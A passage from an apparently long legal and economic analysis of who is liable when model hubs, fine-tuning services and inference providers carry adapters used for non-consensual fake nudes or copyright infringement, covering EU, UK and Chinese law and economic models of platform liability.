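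The DSA forbids member states to impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what users store or to search for illegal activity, but courts may still order a host to deal with specific items. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the Court of Justice allowed an order that also covered identical copies of a defamatory post, and equivalent posts that the host could find without making its own legal assessment. A host can easily find exact copies of an adapter in this way, but not a merged model that contains it. A host that inspects uploads voluntarily and in good faith does not lose its liability exemption merely for doing so, but it must act on any illegal content it learns of through the inspection.

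The DSA's other duties depend on the size of the service:

| Type of service | Main duties |
| --- | --- |
| Any host, however small | A reporting system, reasons for each removal, clear terms of use, and reports to the authorities of suspected crimes that threaten life or safety |
| A public platform with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in both turnover and assets | An internal appeal system, access to outside dispute settlement, priority for "trusted flaggers", suspension of frequent offenders, protection of minors |
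| A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated it | Yearly assessment of systemic risks, measures to reduce them, independent audits, direct supervision by the Commission |

Hugging Face is too large for the DSA's small-company exemption. With 18 million users worldwide, it is probably below the threshold for the largest platforms, although the comparison is rough because the DSA also counts visitors without accounts. Only platforms above that threshold must consider whether their service as a whole contributes to harms such as violence against women. A smaller hub may host thousands of adapters of real women and still handle them one complaint at a time.

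The shield fits an inference provider less well, because it covers information that a user provides, but the provider's own machines make the picture. The provider could invoke it for an adapter that a customer stores on its servers. A fine-tuning service could invoke it for the sixty drawings it receives, but its claim to protection is weaker for the weights it produces from them.

For copyright, Article 17 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive also makes some commercial sharing platforms directly liable for infringing uploads unless they have made their best efforts to obtain a licence and to block works that rightsholders have identified. The directive exempts platforms for developing and sharing open-source software. Hugging Face could plausibly claim this exemption, but a commercial site built around galleries of AI pictures would find that harder.

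### The ban on systems that make intimate images

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act did not include this ban. The Council, which represents national governments, introduced it in March 2026, and the Parliament took up an equivalent ban (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). By then, users of the chatbot Grok had made millions of non-consensual deepfakes within a few days (Köver, 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*). The final vote in June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, 2026, *AI Act*). The amendment entered into force on July 27 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*), and the ban has applied since December 2.

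The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that makes or alters "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activity. The ban does not apply if the person has explicitly consented to the making or alteration. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception where national law recognises a defence, such as for police work or testing a system's safeguards.

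Read alone, those clauses would outlaw most capable image generators. A further paragraph therefore limits the ban on supply to two situations. One is that making such material is the system's intended purpose. The other has two parts, both of which must be true:

- The material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification".
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

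A business that merely uses a system breaks the ban only if it uses it for the purpose of making the forbidden material.

Most disputes will probably be about the safeguards. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives examples in its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and accepting complaints. Under the recitals, safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article is stricter. It requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, and recitals can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Even so, the overall test resembles negligence more than strict liability,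 since a provider with good filters does not break the ban just because one user gets past them.

The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices, so publishing a nudification system under a free licence is no defence. The recitals do allow authorities to consider how a provider released its system when they decide what correction is reasonable. This is sensible, because a developer cannot repair weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. An open developer's main chance to prevent misuse is therefore before release, when it chooses the data and training, though someone else may undo that work within hours by using an adapter.

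The ban is fairly narrow. It excludes cartoonish images, nudes of unidentifiable people, and edits to an existing intimate picture that don't expose more of the person or change the sexual activity. Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance fears that limiting the ban to identifiable people will create loopholes in enforcement, according to Köver. A developer may still offer a tool intended for sexual images of real people, but the recitals call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate those people's consent.

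Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum is the higher figure for most companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms. A small company with €4 million in turnover could be fined at most €280,000, and a group with €1 billion up to €70 million. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce the ban, and individuals may complain to them or go directly to court.

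NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported a day after the ban began that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. This shows that not all operators had withdrawn in advance, but one day is too short a period to judge the law. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, criticises the ban as rushed and points out that companies can still export systems that are prohibited within the EU.

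### Whether the ban reaches the uploader, the hub and the hosted demo

Suppose someone in Lyon trains an adapter on sixty photographs of a colleague and uploads it to a hub. The uploader's first defence would be that the ban covers AI systems, and an adapter is not one. The AI Act's original recitals treat a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. An adapter is even less complete, because it does nothing without a base model. A regulator could answer that an adapter with a ready-made workflow and instructions is in practice a system, and that the opposite reading would make the ban easy to avoid. The definition of an AI system is broad enough to make this arguable, but the argument would be hard to make for a bare weights file.

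The uploader's other defence is that this was a hobby. Placing a system on the market means supplying it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even if the supply is free. An uploader who sells subscriptions or early access is probably acting commercially, while one who shares a file among friends probably isn't. The rule on use has a similar gap, because the Act's definition of a deployer, its term for a user, excludes people acting in a purely personal and non-professional capacity. A man who makes fake nudes of a colleague at home is instead subject to criminal law. A 2024 directive requires member states to make it a crime by June 2027 to share sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm.

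The ban also fits poorly with a hub that stores the file. It refers to placing a system on the market, which means supplying it for the first time. The Act calls a business that passes on someone else's system a "distributor", and the ban has no separate clause for distributors. A regulator might argue that a hub established in the EU is an "importer" when it brings an American uploader's system to Europe, because importers place systems on the market. But the AI Act expressly preserves the DSA's liability rules, so the hub could still rely on the hosting shield.

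The ban would then affect the hub through the DSA. A system that breaks the AI Act is illegal content, and once a convincing notice identifies it, the hub must remove it or risk liability. The European Commission used the DSA in a related way on the ban's first day, asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. It did not name a model hub. The Commission's direct powers cover the largest platforms, while a smaller hub answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it is established or has its legal representative.

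A hosted demo is the easiest target because an adapter joined to a base model and given a prompt box is plainly an AI system. If the demo is advertised as a way to undress people in photographs, its purpose is also clear. Whoever offers the demo under their own name is its provider, and on Hugging Face Spaces that is usually the user who wrote it. Hugging Face could argue that it only rents out the processor, as a web host does, but this would be harder to argue if the company itself had built the prompt box and attached it to a model's page.

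The safeguards test applies directly to an inference provider that lets customers load any adapter. Customers can misuse a face adapter without modifying anything, and this misuse is foreseeable, so the provider needs working filters. The European Union expects more from providers that keep effective control "through a platform or a web interface", such as following up and reporting cases of misuse.

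The position of the base model's developer depends on the phrase "significant technical modification". Training an adapter on a woman's photographs may well be one, but loading an adapter that someone else has trained takes only a click or a few lines of code. Unless loading counts, every developer of a popular open image model may have to guard against adapters that strangers publish later. If it does count, a developer only has to make sure that the model refuses to make nudes as released. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for public comment until January 8, 2027.

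### Product liability

The AI Act's fines go to the state. An injured person may seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries that defective products cause, and it expressly treats software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses.

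The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. A woman diagnosed with depression after strangers used a commercial tool to make fake nudes of her might have a claim. The directive excludes purely economic loss, so the illustrator would not have one. A breach of privacy or discrimination isn't enough on its own either.

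Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. A company that fine-tunes an open model and sells the result could therefore be strictly liable for it. Open-source software that people write or share non-commercially is exempt. This protects hobbyists, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the whole product.

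Hubs face little risk of liability under these rules. A platform is liable only if it lets consumers make contracts with traders and presents the product so that an average consumer would think the platform, or a trader under its control, was supplying it. Even then, it can avoid liability by naming a responsible manufacturer or supplier within a month of the victim's request. A hub that offers a hobbyist's free adapter under the hobbyist's username meets none of these conditions, but one that sold anonymous creators' models through its own branded store might meet all of them.

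### *Russmedia* and data protection

European data protection law may expose hubs to more liability than the product rules do. In 2018 an unknown person posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian classifieds site that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. Such prompt removal would have been a strong defence under the ordinary hosting rules.

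In December 2025 the Court of Justice held that Russmedia could not use the hosting shield to escape its duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It regarded the company and the person who posted the advertisement as joint controllers of the personal data in it, partly because Russmedia's terms let the company use and pass on advertisements for its own commercial purposes. The operator of such a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, before publishing them. It must then check whether the advertiser is the person shown. If not, it must refuse publication unless the person shown has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying. The Court did not consider these duties to be general monitoring.

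If the ruling applies to model hubs, it could matter more to them than the AI Act's ban does. Fake nudes on an adapter's page are personal data about a real woman, and a hub that waited for her complaint before acting would already have broken the rules. Whether the weights are also personal data is less certain. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must examine each case. An adapter made only to reproduce one named woman's face is among the least anonymous kinds of model.

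A hub has reasonable arguments for distinguishing *Russmedia*. That case concerned an advertising marketplace whose terms gave the company wide rights over the advertisements. A hub that claims only the rights it needs to store and display files can argue that the uploader alone decides how to use the data. An advertisement's text and photographs are also much easier to check than a model's weights. But an adapter's page contains text and pictures too, so a hub could apply the *Russmedia* checks to titles, tags and samples without testing any models.

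### British offences and Ofcom

Britain kept a hosting shield similar to the DSA's after leaving the EU. Its criminal law on child abuse images covered synthetic pictures long before modern AI. The Protection of Children Act 1978, as amended in 1994, forbids making, distributing or showing an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child. It defines a pseudo-photograph as an image, "made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever", that appears to be a photograph. The definition extends to stored data "capable of conversion" into such an image. That wording resembles the American wording on visual depictions and raises the same doubt about whether it covers an adapter.

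The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, avoids that doubt by targeting the tool. The bill makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers programs and information in electronic form, so it seems to include a bare adapter, which the AI Act may not cover. The words "made or adapted" should exclude a general-purpose image model that criminals misuse. Safety testers worried that they might commit an offence by checking whether a model can produce such images, and in November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised organisations run those tests.

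The bill has exceptions for internet services, modelled on the older hosting rules. A host commits no offence by storing a user's file if it does not know what the file is and removes it promptly once it does. For a hub, the penalty for failing this test is prison rather than damages. If an uploader gives an adapter a harmless name, the hub could store it for years without committing an offence. But a hub that receives a precise report has a strong reason to delete the file before investigating.

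The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. In December 2025 the government said it would also ban making and supplying nudification tools. A general image editor that can change a coat into a dress may also be able to remove the person's clothes, so such a ban will have to deal with the same problem as the EU's safeguards test.

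The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services where users can come across what other users upload, and it defines content to include "data of any description". The Act therefore seems to cover a public model hub with enough British users, including the model files it hosts. Services under the Act must assess the risk that people will use them for illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove such content swiftly when they learn of it. If possessing a particular image generator is a crime, the file is itself illegal content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

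In November 2025 Ofcom used these powers indirectly against a nudification site, fining its operator, Itai Tech, £50,000 for failing to check the ages of visitors to a pornographic service. In 2026 the European Commission, the Irish data protection authority, Ofcom and the British privacy regulator all opened formal investigations over AI-generated sexual images such as Grok's, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

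Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against illegal intimate images. According to Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery*, it is changing its codes to recommend that certain platforms use hash matching. Hash matching turns an image into a digital fingerprint so that a platform can recognise it when someone uploads it again. A hub could use the method on sample pictures, but it would not catch the new images that an adapter can produce, because their fingerprints are not in any database.

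### The Ultraman cases

Chinese courts have gone further than European or American ones in dealing with a platform whose users train models. A Shanghai company that holds rights in China to Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero, sued a Hangzhou company whose website let users upload pictures, train a LoRA adapter on them and share the result. Users had published adapters trained on Ultraman pictures, and other people could use them on the same site to generate more pictures of the character. The Hangzhou company was therefore a fine-tuning service, a hub and an inference provider.

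The rightsholder argued that the platform had infringed its copyright directly. The Hangzhou Internet Court disagreed in September 2024, because users had supplied the pictures and decided to train and publish the adapters. It held that the platform had helped users infringe the right to distribute the work online. Chinese law requires fault for this kind of liability, and a platform is at fault if it knew or should have known of the infringement and did not take the necessary measures.

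The court decided what the platform should have known by looking at the nature of the service, how it made money, how famous the character was, how visible the infringement was and what the company could have done about it. Ultraman is very well known in China, and the site displayed the pictures and adapters prominently, including in a section for well-known characters, so the company could hardly have missed them. The adapters could also reproduce the character reliably, which made the likely harm greater than that of a single copied picture. The court thought that earning money from users' payments required the company to take more care. The measures the company took after the lawsuit began also suggested that it could have acted earlier.

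The court ordered the company to stop the infringement and pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,000), a tenth of what the rightsholder had asked for. It rejected a separate claim for unfair competition. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment in December 2024. The sum is small, but a platform that hosts adapters for several hundred famous characters could face as many claims.

An American court would probably analyse the same facts differently after *Cox*. The Hangzhou company would be liable for contributory infringement only if it had encouraged infringement or built a service tailored to it, and actual knowledge would not be enough. A section of the site for famous characters might be evidence of encouragement. The users' payments would matter to a vicarious claim, though the plaintiff would have to connect them to Ultraman in particular.

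A different Ultraman case shows that liability depends heavily on who runs the model. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on a website that generated Ultraman pictures by passing users' prompts to another company's model, with no user-trained adapters involved. The court held the website directly liable for copying and adapting the character, awarded 10,000 yuan and required it to block prompts that would produce more such pictures. It refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data because the website had not trained the model. The Guangzhou website was therefore directly liable even though it had neither trained nor stored the model, while the Hangzhou platform, which had supplied both the training tools and the hosting, was liable only for assisting its users.

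After the Hangzhou ruling, a Shanghai district court heard a case about adapters for Medusa, a character from the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. It held the user who had trained and published them liable, but not the platform. Trial rulings in China do not bind other courts, and under a "should have known" standard the result will vary with the facts. A platform that keeps famous characters off its front page and answers complaints has a much better defence than one that gives those characters their own category.

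### Whether a model contains the works it learned

The pictures on the sites were obvious copies, so the Ultraman courts did not need to decide whether an adapter is itself a copy. Courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions on that question within a week of each other in November 2025.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photograph agency originally sued over both the training and the outputs of Stable Diffusion. It dropped those claims during the trial, partly because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible can count as an "article" under the relevant law. But she held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy, because they had never stored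 Getty's photographs. In her view, it was not enough that the model had learned patterns from them. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". ChatGPT had reproduced substantial parts of them in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court inferred that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics. It held that this counted as reproduction, even though the words exist in the model only as probabilities spread across its weights, because the text could be retrieved by technical means. The court refused to apply Germany's exception for text and data mining, since memorising a whole lyric goes beyond analysing it. It held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs because the prompts had been so simple. OpenAI said it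 disagreed with the ruling and was considering an appeal.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The English judge decided on the basis that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store the photographs, whereas the German court could compare ChatGPT's answers with printed lyrics. The statutes also differ, since the English claim required the model to be an infringing copy and the German one required only a reproduction in any form. The courts still disagree on principle, because the English judge focused on what the weights hold and the German court on what a user can get out of them.

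The German approach is the stricter one for a hub. If a plain prompt makes the fan's adapter return one of the illustrator's sixty drawings, the adapter is a copy of that drawing under the Munich ruling, and each download distributes it. The hosting shield still protects the hub until it receives her notice, but the hub would struggle to argue that a notice showing the prompt and the two pictures side by side needs detailed legal examination. Under the English ruling, the hub could reply that the file stores no drawings, but this argument is weaker for an adapter trained on sixty drawings because it is more likely than Stable Diffusion to have memorised them.

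## What economic models of platform liability predict

A platform that hosts a fan's adapter has different duties in California, Munich and Hangzhou. Since the 1980s, legal economists have tried to work out which such duties do more good than harm. They treat liability as a price that changes how a host behaves. A host that must pay for harm its users cause will monitor uploads more closely, remove more of them, charge more or shut down. Economists disagree about whether it will take the right level of precaution.

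### The case for making the host pay

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they didn't commit or mainly profit from but might have prevented. An accountant who can refuse to approve a client's false accounts is one such gatekeeper, and so is a hub that can delete a file.

Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, apply the idea to internet providers whose customers spread computer viruses. They begin with a case in which gatekeeper liability is unnecessary, that of a delivery driver who is easy to identify and can pay for any accident. The driver and the employer will agree that whoever can inspect the van more cheaply should do it, so it hardly matters which of them the law makes liable. This arrangement fails if nobody can find the driver, if the driver can't pay, or if the two can't easily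 bargain. Virus writers hide their identities, and few could pay for damage that sometimes runs to billions of dollars. Economists call wrongdoers who can't pay damages "judgment-proof". Someone who anonymously uploads an adapter of a colleague is often hard to hold liable for the same reasons.

That alone does not justify suing somebody else. Lichtman and Posner would also want the other party to be able to detect or deter the wrong, or to be running an activity so harmful that it would be better to raise its price and reduce its scale. For internet providers, they rely on the ability to detect and deter. They are wary of shrinking the activity because each new subscriber also benefits other people in ways the provider cannot charge for. They doubt that telephone companies should be liable for crank calls, since screening would disrupt many legitimate ones. But they are critical of companies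 that arrange to lack control, such as taxi firms that put each cab in a separate corporation. On that reasoning, a hub could not use its own decision never to inspect anything as an excuse.

*Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) concludes that the economic case for platform immunity is unsound, partly because many harms fall on people outside the platform's network, many wrongdoers are judgment-proof, and platforms can now monitor with AI. The first two reasons clearly hold for fake nudes, while the third depends on how well anyone can test a model file. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), which concerns corporate wrongdoing, supports gatekeeper liability only where adding it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, and argues that the conditions for this are hard to establish.

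### The case against: a host pays for harm but misses the benefits

Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, accepts that users are often beyond the reach of the law and that hosts can stop them at little cost, but objects that a strictly liable host pays for all the harm its users do while receiving little of the benefit.

In Hamdani's example, each photograph on a website is worth 200 and has a 10% chance of infringing copyright, which would cause harm of 1,000. Two filters cost the same. Out of a thousand photographs, filter A catches 50 of the 100 infringing ones and makes no mistakes. Filter B catches 60 but also deletes 90 lawful ones. Switching from A to B prevents harm worth 10,000 but deletes 100 more photographs, worth 20,000. A strictly liable owner who runs the site on her own computer therefore chooses A. A web host paid a fixed fee chooses B, because it saves 10,000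 in damages and loses nothing when the photographs are deleted.

Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, uses the term "collateral censorship" for what such a host does when it suppresses other people's speech to avoid liability for it. Wu objects because a host suppresses more speech than the speakers themselves would under the same law, not because the law deters some speech, as any libel law does. The host gets none of the speaker's reputation, revenge or pleasure in self-expression, and it loses almost no advertising income when one post disappears. It also knows less than the speaker, since the fan knows which drawings went into the adapter and the hub would have to find out.

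By the same reasoning, Wu would deny immunity to a business that is really the speaker, and to one sued over a duty that only an intermediary could owe, such as a promise to scan a customer's email for viruses. A hub that broke a promise to test every adapter for child abuse imagery would have no good claim to immunity from a suit over that promise.

Lichtman and Posner reply to Hamdani that sellers in every competitive market earn little from the marginal sale. They also argue that if subscribers benefit other people, the government should subsidise subscriptions and leave liability unchanged, just as nobody proposes relaxing the health code for restaurants because they bring trade to their neighbours. This is a good answer for a business that can charge risky customers more, but a poor one for a hub that stores hobbyists' files for free. The two sides also have different material in mind.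 A virus has almost no lawful value, so deleting a doubtful one does little harm, whereas a doubtful adapter may be lawful and useful.

### When it pays to delete a model

An example with invented figures shows how far the host's interest can depart from everyone else's. A hub earns b = $2 from a model that is worth v = $200 to society. If the model is unlawful, it does harm of H = $10,000, and the hub then has a probability q = 0.01 of having to pay D = $100,000. Let p be the probability that the model is unlawful. The hub expects to pay p × q × D for keeping it, so it removes the model when

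p > b/(qD) = 2/1,000 = 0.2%.

Society is better off without the model only when the expected harm, p × H, exceeds its value:

p > v/H = 200/10,000 = 2%.

The hub removes every model between these thresholds, even though hosting them creates more value than harm on average. If 1,000 models each have a 1% chance of being unlawful, about ten will be, and deleting all 1,000 prevents $100,000 of harm but destroys $200,000 of value. The hub still deletes them because it earns $2 from hosting each one and expects to pay $10 in liability.

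The hub removes too many models, even though it expects to pay only $1,000 for each unlawful one, a tenth of the harm, because it collects only a hundredth of the value. In general, a host removes too much when its share of the value (b/v) is smaller than the share of the harm it expects to pay (qD/H).

The same gap discourages hubs from inspecting models. Suppose there were a perfect test for unlawfulness. Using it on one of the 1% models would be worth $98 to society, because it would avoid $100 of expected harm and give up $2 of expected value. It would be worth $1.98 to the hub, which would have a 99% chance of keeping its $2. If the test costs $10, the hub will skip it and delete the model.

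### Hosts too poor to pay

If the hub is a small company that can pay at most $5,000, its expected payment for an unlawful model falls to $50 and its removal threshold rises to 2/50, or 4%. A model with a 3% chance of being unlawful does $300 of expected harm and is worth $200, so the hub should remove it. But the hub keeps the model because it gains $2 from hosting it and expects to pay only $1.50.

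Spier (2023), drawing on work by the economist Steven Shavell, describes the general judgment-proof problem, in which people who can escape liability take too little care and engage in too much of the harmful activity. The example understates this problem because it applies the $5,000 limit to each model separately, when in practice one pool of assets has to cover every claim. A hub that already expects one lawsuit to bankrupt it loses nothing more by hosting another unlawful model. A law that makes a rich hub delete too many models can therefore still leave a poor hub deleting too few.

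### Changing the rule

The table applies other rules to the same figures.

| Rule | What the hub removes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability, damages of $100,000 | Models above 0.2% | Too much removal |
| The same, but the hub can pay only $5,000 | Models above 4% | Too little removal |
| Strict liability, damages of $10,000 | Models above 2% | The right amount |
| Immunity | Nothing, for legal reasons | Too little removal |
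| Liability after notice, with q rising to 10% | Nothing before a complaint, models above 0.02% after one | Errors in both directions |
| Negligence, with courts drawing the line at 2% | Models above 2% | The right amount |

Under immunity the hub expects to pay nothing, so it has no legal reason to delete even a model that is certainly unlawful. Keeping that model earns the hub $2 and costs society a net $9,800.

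A notice rule gives the hub immunity until somebody complains. After that, the hub faces the full damages, and its chance of having to pay them, q, probably rises because a victim has come forward with evidence. If q rises from 1% to 10%, the hub will keep the model only if it is more than 99.98% sure that the model is lawful. Wu warns that such a rule lets almost anyone get a model removed by complaining. Experiments with false notices can test this claim. Counter-notices can undo some of these removals, and the EU's exception for notices that need detailed legal examination lowers q for doubtful complaints.

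Hamdani proposes three remedies, and the example shows how each can fail. One is to keep strict liability but reduce the penalty. Cutting damages to $10,000 moves the hub's threshold to exactly 2%. But this works only for hosts that lose money with each deletion, such as auction sites that take a percentage of every sale. If the hub loses nothing by deleting (b is zero), it will delete anything that might be unlawful, however small the damages.

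Another remedy is to regulate the relationship between host and customer so that they can bargain more easily. If a model has a 1% chance of being unlawful, and the hub earns $2 from hosting it but expects to pay $10 in liability, the uploader could in principle pay the hub $8 to keep it. Few hobbyists would do that, and working out each model's price would probably cost more than $8.

Hamdani's remaining option is for the state to decide how much monitoring is enough, through a regulator or a negligence rule. A court that draws the line at 2% gives the hub the right incentive, since keeping a model just above the line earns $2 and costs an expected $20. That incentive depends on the court's accuracy, because the hub will delete a 1% model if it sees more than a one-in-five chance that a court would wrongly find it negligent for keeping the model.

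The subsidy that Lichtman and Posner prefer would also work in theory. Paying the hub $18 per model would raise b to $20 and the hub's threshold to 2%. But the subsidy would cost $54 million for three million models, and it would reward the hub for hosting worthless models.

### A model in which the platform sets a price

The example leaves out the platform's ability to charge for access, which Hua and Spier (2024) include in *Holding Platforms Liable*. In their main model, businesses pay a platform for each contact with its users, as advertisers do. Harmful businesses gain more from each contact than safe ones, but do more damage than they gain. The platform can't tell the two types apart without costly auditing. When a user suffers harm d, a court can make the business pay w_s and the platform w_p, up to d in total.

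Suppose the loss from each instance of harm, d, is 100 and none of the businesses can pay damages. A safe business gains 20 from each contact and causes harm 10% of the time, so the contact adds 10 to social welfare. A harmful business gains 30 and causes harm half the time, so its contact subtracts 20. The platform charges 20, the most that safe businesses will pay, and the harmful ones also join because they would pay up to 30. A higher price would drive out the safe businesses first.

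If the platform is immune, it earns 20 from each harmful contact and has no reason to audit. If it is liable for the full 100, it expects to pay 50 on each harmful contact and loses 30 after its fee. Society loses only 20, so the platform audits too much. The difference is the profit of 10 that the harmful business keeps. At a liability of 80, the platform loses exactly 20 and audits the right amount. Hua and Spier's general result for businesses that can pay little is

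w_p = d − w_s − (1 − θ_g/θ_b)(ŵ − w_s),

where θ_g and θ_b are the probabilities of harm from safe and harmful businesses, and ŵ is the level of business liability at which both types would profit equally from joining. Here ŵ is 25, and the formula gives 100 − 0.8 × 25 = 80. If businesses can pay more than ŵ, the platform can drive out the harmful ones by raising its price, though it may need some liability to make that worthwhile. If they can pay enough, platform liability is unnecessary.

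The result depends on counting the harmful business's gain as a social benefit. That is defensible for a careless advertiser, but few people would count the satisfaction of a man who makes fake nudes of a colleague. If his gain of 30 is excluded, society loses 50 from each contact. A fully liable platform loses only 30 because it still collects its fee, so even full liability would be too weak.

Hua and Spier also find that if audits sometimes block safe businesses by mistake, the platform's liability should be at least as high as it would be without those mistakes, and sometimes higher. Hamdani and Wu seem to argue the opposite, and the difference lies in who benefits from safe businesses. When businesses can pay little in damages, Hua and Spier's platform takes a safe business's whole gain as its fee and loses that fee with each wrongful block, whereas Hamdani's web host loses nothing.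 A service that charges a good price for each picture is closer to Hua and Spier's platform, and a free hub is closer to Hamdani's host.

Another version of the model covers shops such as Amazon, where users choose whether to buy. Users who fear dangerous goods will pay less, which gives the platform its own reason to audit. If buyers can see the platform's efforts and take all the harm into account, liability is unnecessary and can make matters worse. This might apply to a hub whose customers worry about faulty coding models, but it doesn't apply to nudification adapters, because they hurt people other than those who download them.

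### Competition and innovation

*Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo 2023) models sellers who decide how much to invest in safety. A platform in this model won't accept liability voluntarily, because that would reduce sellers' investment. Imposing liability is more likely to benefit consumers when the platform faces competition or has weak market power, and less likely when sellers are judgment-proof (unable to pay damages). The finding about judgment-proof sellers seems to conflict with Hua and Spier's, but in both models liability encourages the platform to screen out sellers who can't pay. The case for liability therefore depends heavily on whether screening works. Zennyo also finds that rules aimed only at established platforms may deter new ones from entering, even though an exemption would be expected to favour newcomers.

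Liability's effect on innovation is also complicated. Hua and Spier describe a 2022 model by Jeon and colleagues in which removing infringing products encourages rights holders to create more but makes the platform less competitive, so liability can harm consumers. The illustrator might draw more if hubs deleted imitations of her work. But people also build new models from existing ones, and most derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 descend from two models. If a hub had deleted those two early on, neither the hub nor the uploaders would have known about the later models that were never built.

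### What the theory cannot settle

In the example, whether strict liability makes the hub delete too many models depends on v. If the model is worth $20 to society instead of $200, society's threshold for deletion falls to 0.2%, and the hub deletes exactly the right amount. Many rarely downloaded models may be worth no more than that, while a few with many descendants are worth far more. The theory derives results from these values but doesn't include a way to measure them.

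Concern for its reputation can lead a hub to delete more or less. If each deletion cost the hub $18 in lost goodwill among uploaders, strict liability would give it the right deletion threshold without any reform. Bad publicity about fake nudes would make it delete more, even under immunity. A reply to Lichtman and Posner argues that internet providers already enforce informal rules against malware without legal liability, according to its abstract on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2012). Model hubs may do something similar. But malware damages the providers' own networks and customers, whereas a woman whose face appears in an adapter may have no dealings with the hub.

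The formula is hard to apply to harms with many victims. A model that does $10 of harm to each of 1,000 people does the same $10,000 of damage as before, but nobody will sue alone over $10, so q is close to zero. A class action could reverse that. Lichtman and Posner assume that the company they want to hold liable can pay, but they acknowledge that it may not be able to if the harm is catastrophic. If a safety-stripped model helped someone cause $20 billion of damage, the claims would exceed the $12.93 billion that NVIDIA agreed to pay for Hugging Face.

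Uncertainty about causation affects both H and q. When a host decides whether to delete a model, H should count only the harm that deletion would prevent. If nine other sites carry the same file, deletion by one hub may prevent almost no harm, yet a court could still order that hub to pay full damages. If a victim can't show which of several adapters produced a picture of her, the hosts may all avoid paying damages, although the harm to her is just as great.

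## Experiments on how hosts respond to takedown notices

The economic models predict that a host will delete almost anything after a complaint, because each file earns the host so little. Researchers have tested this by posting lawful material, complaining about it under a false name and seeing what the host did. Three such tests, in 2003, 2004 and 2011, mostly support the prediction, though they covered only 19 companies in total. A later laboratory experiment tested whether hosts remove less when wrongful removals cost them money.

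### Mill and Multatuli

In 2003 three Oxford researchers, Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung, posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* on two websites, one hosted by a large British internet provider and the other by a large American one. The text defends freedom of the press and had long been out of copyright. They then complained to both companies on behalf of a fictitious John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. The British provider took the page down almost immediately, while the American one replied with detailed questions (Ahlert, *How Liberty was lost on the internet*, 2004).

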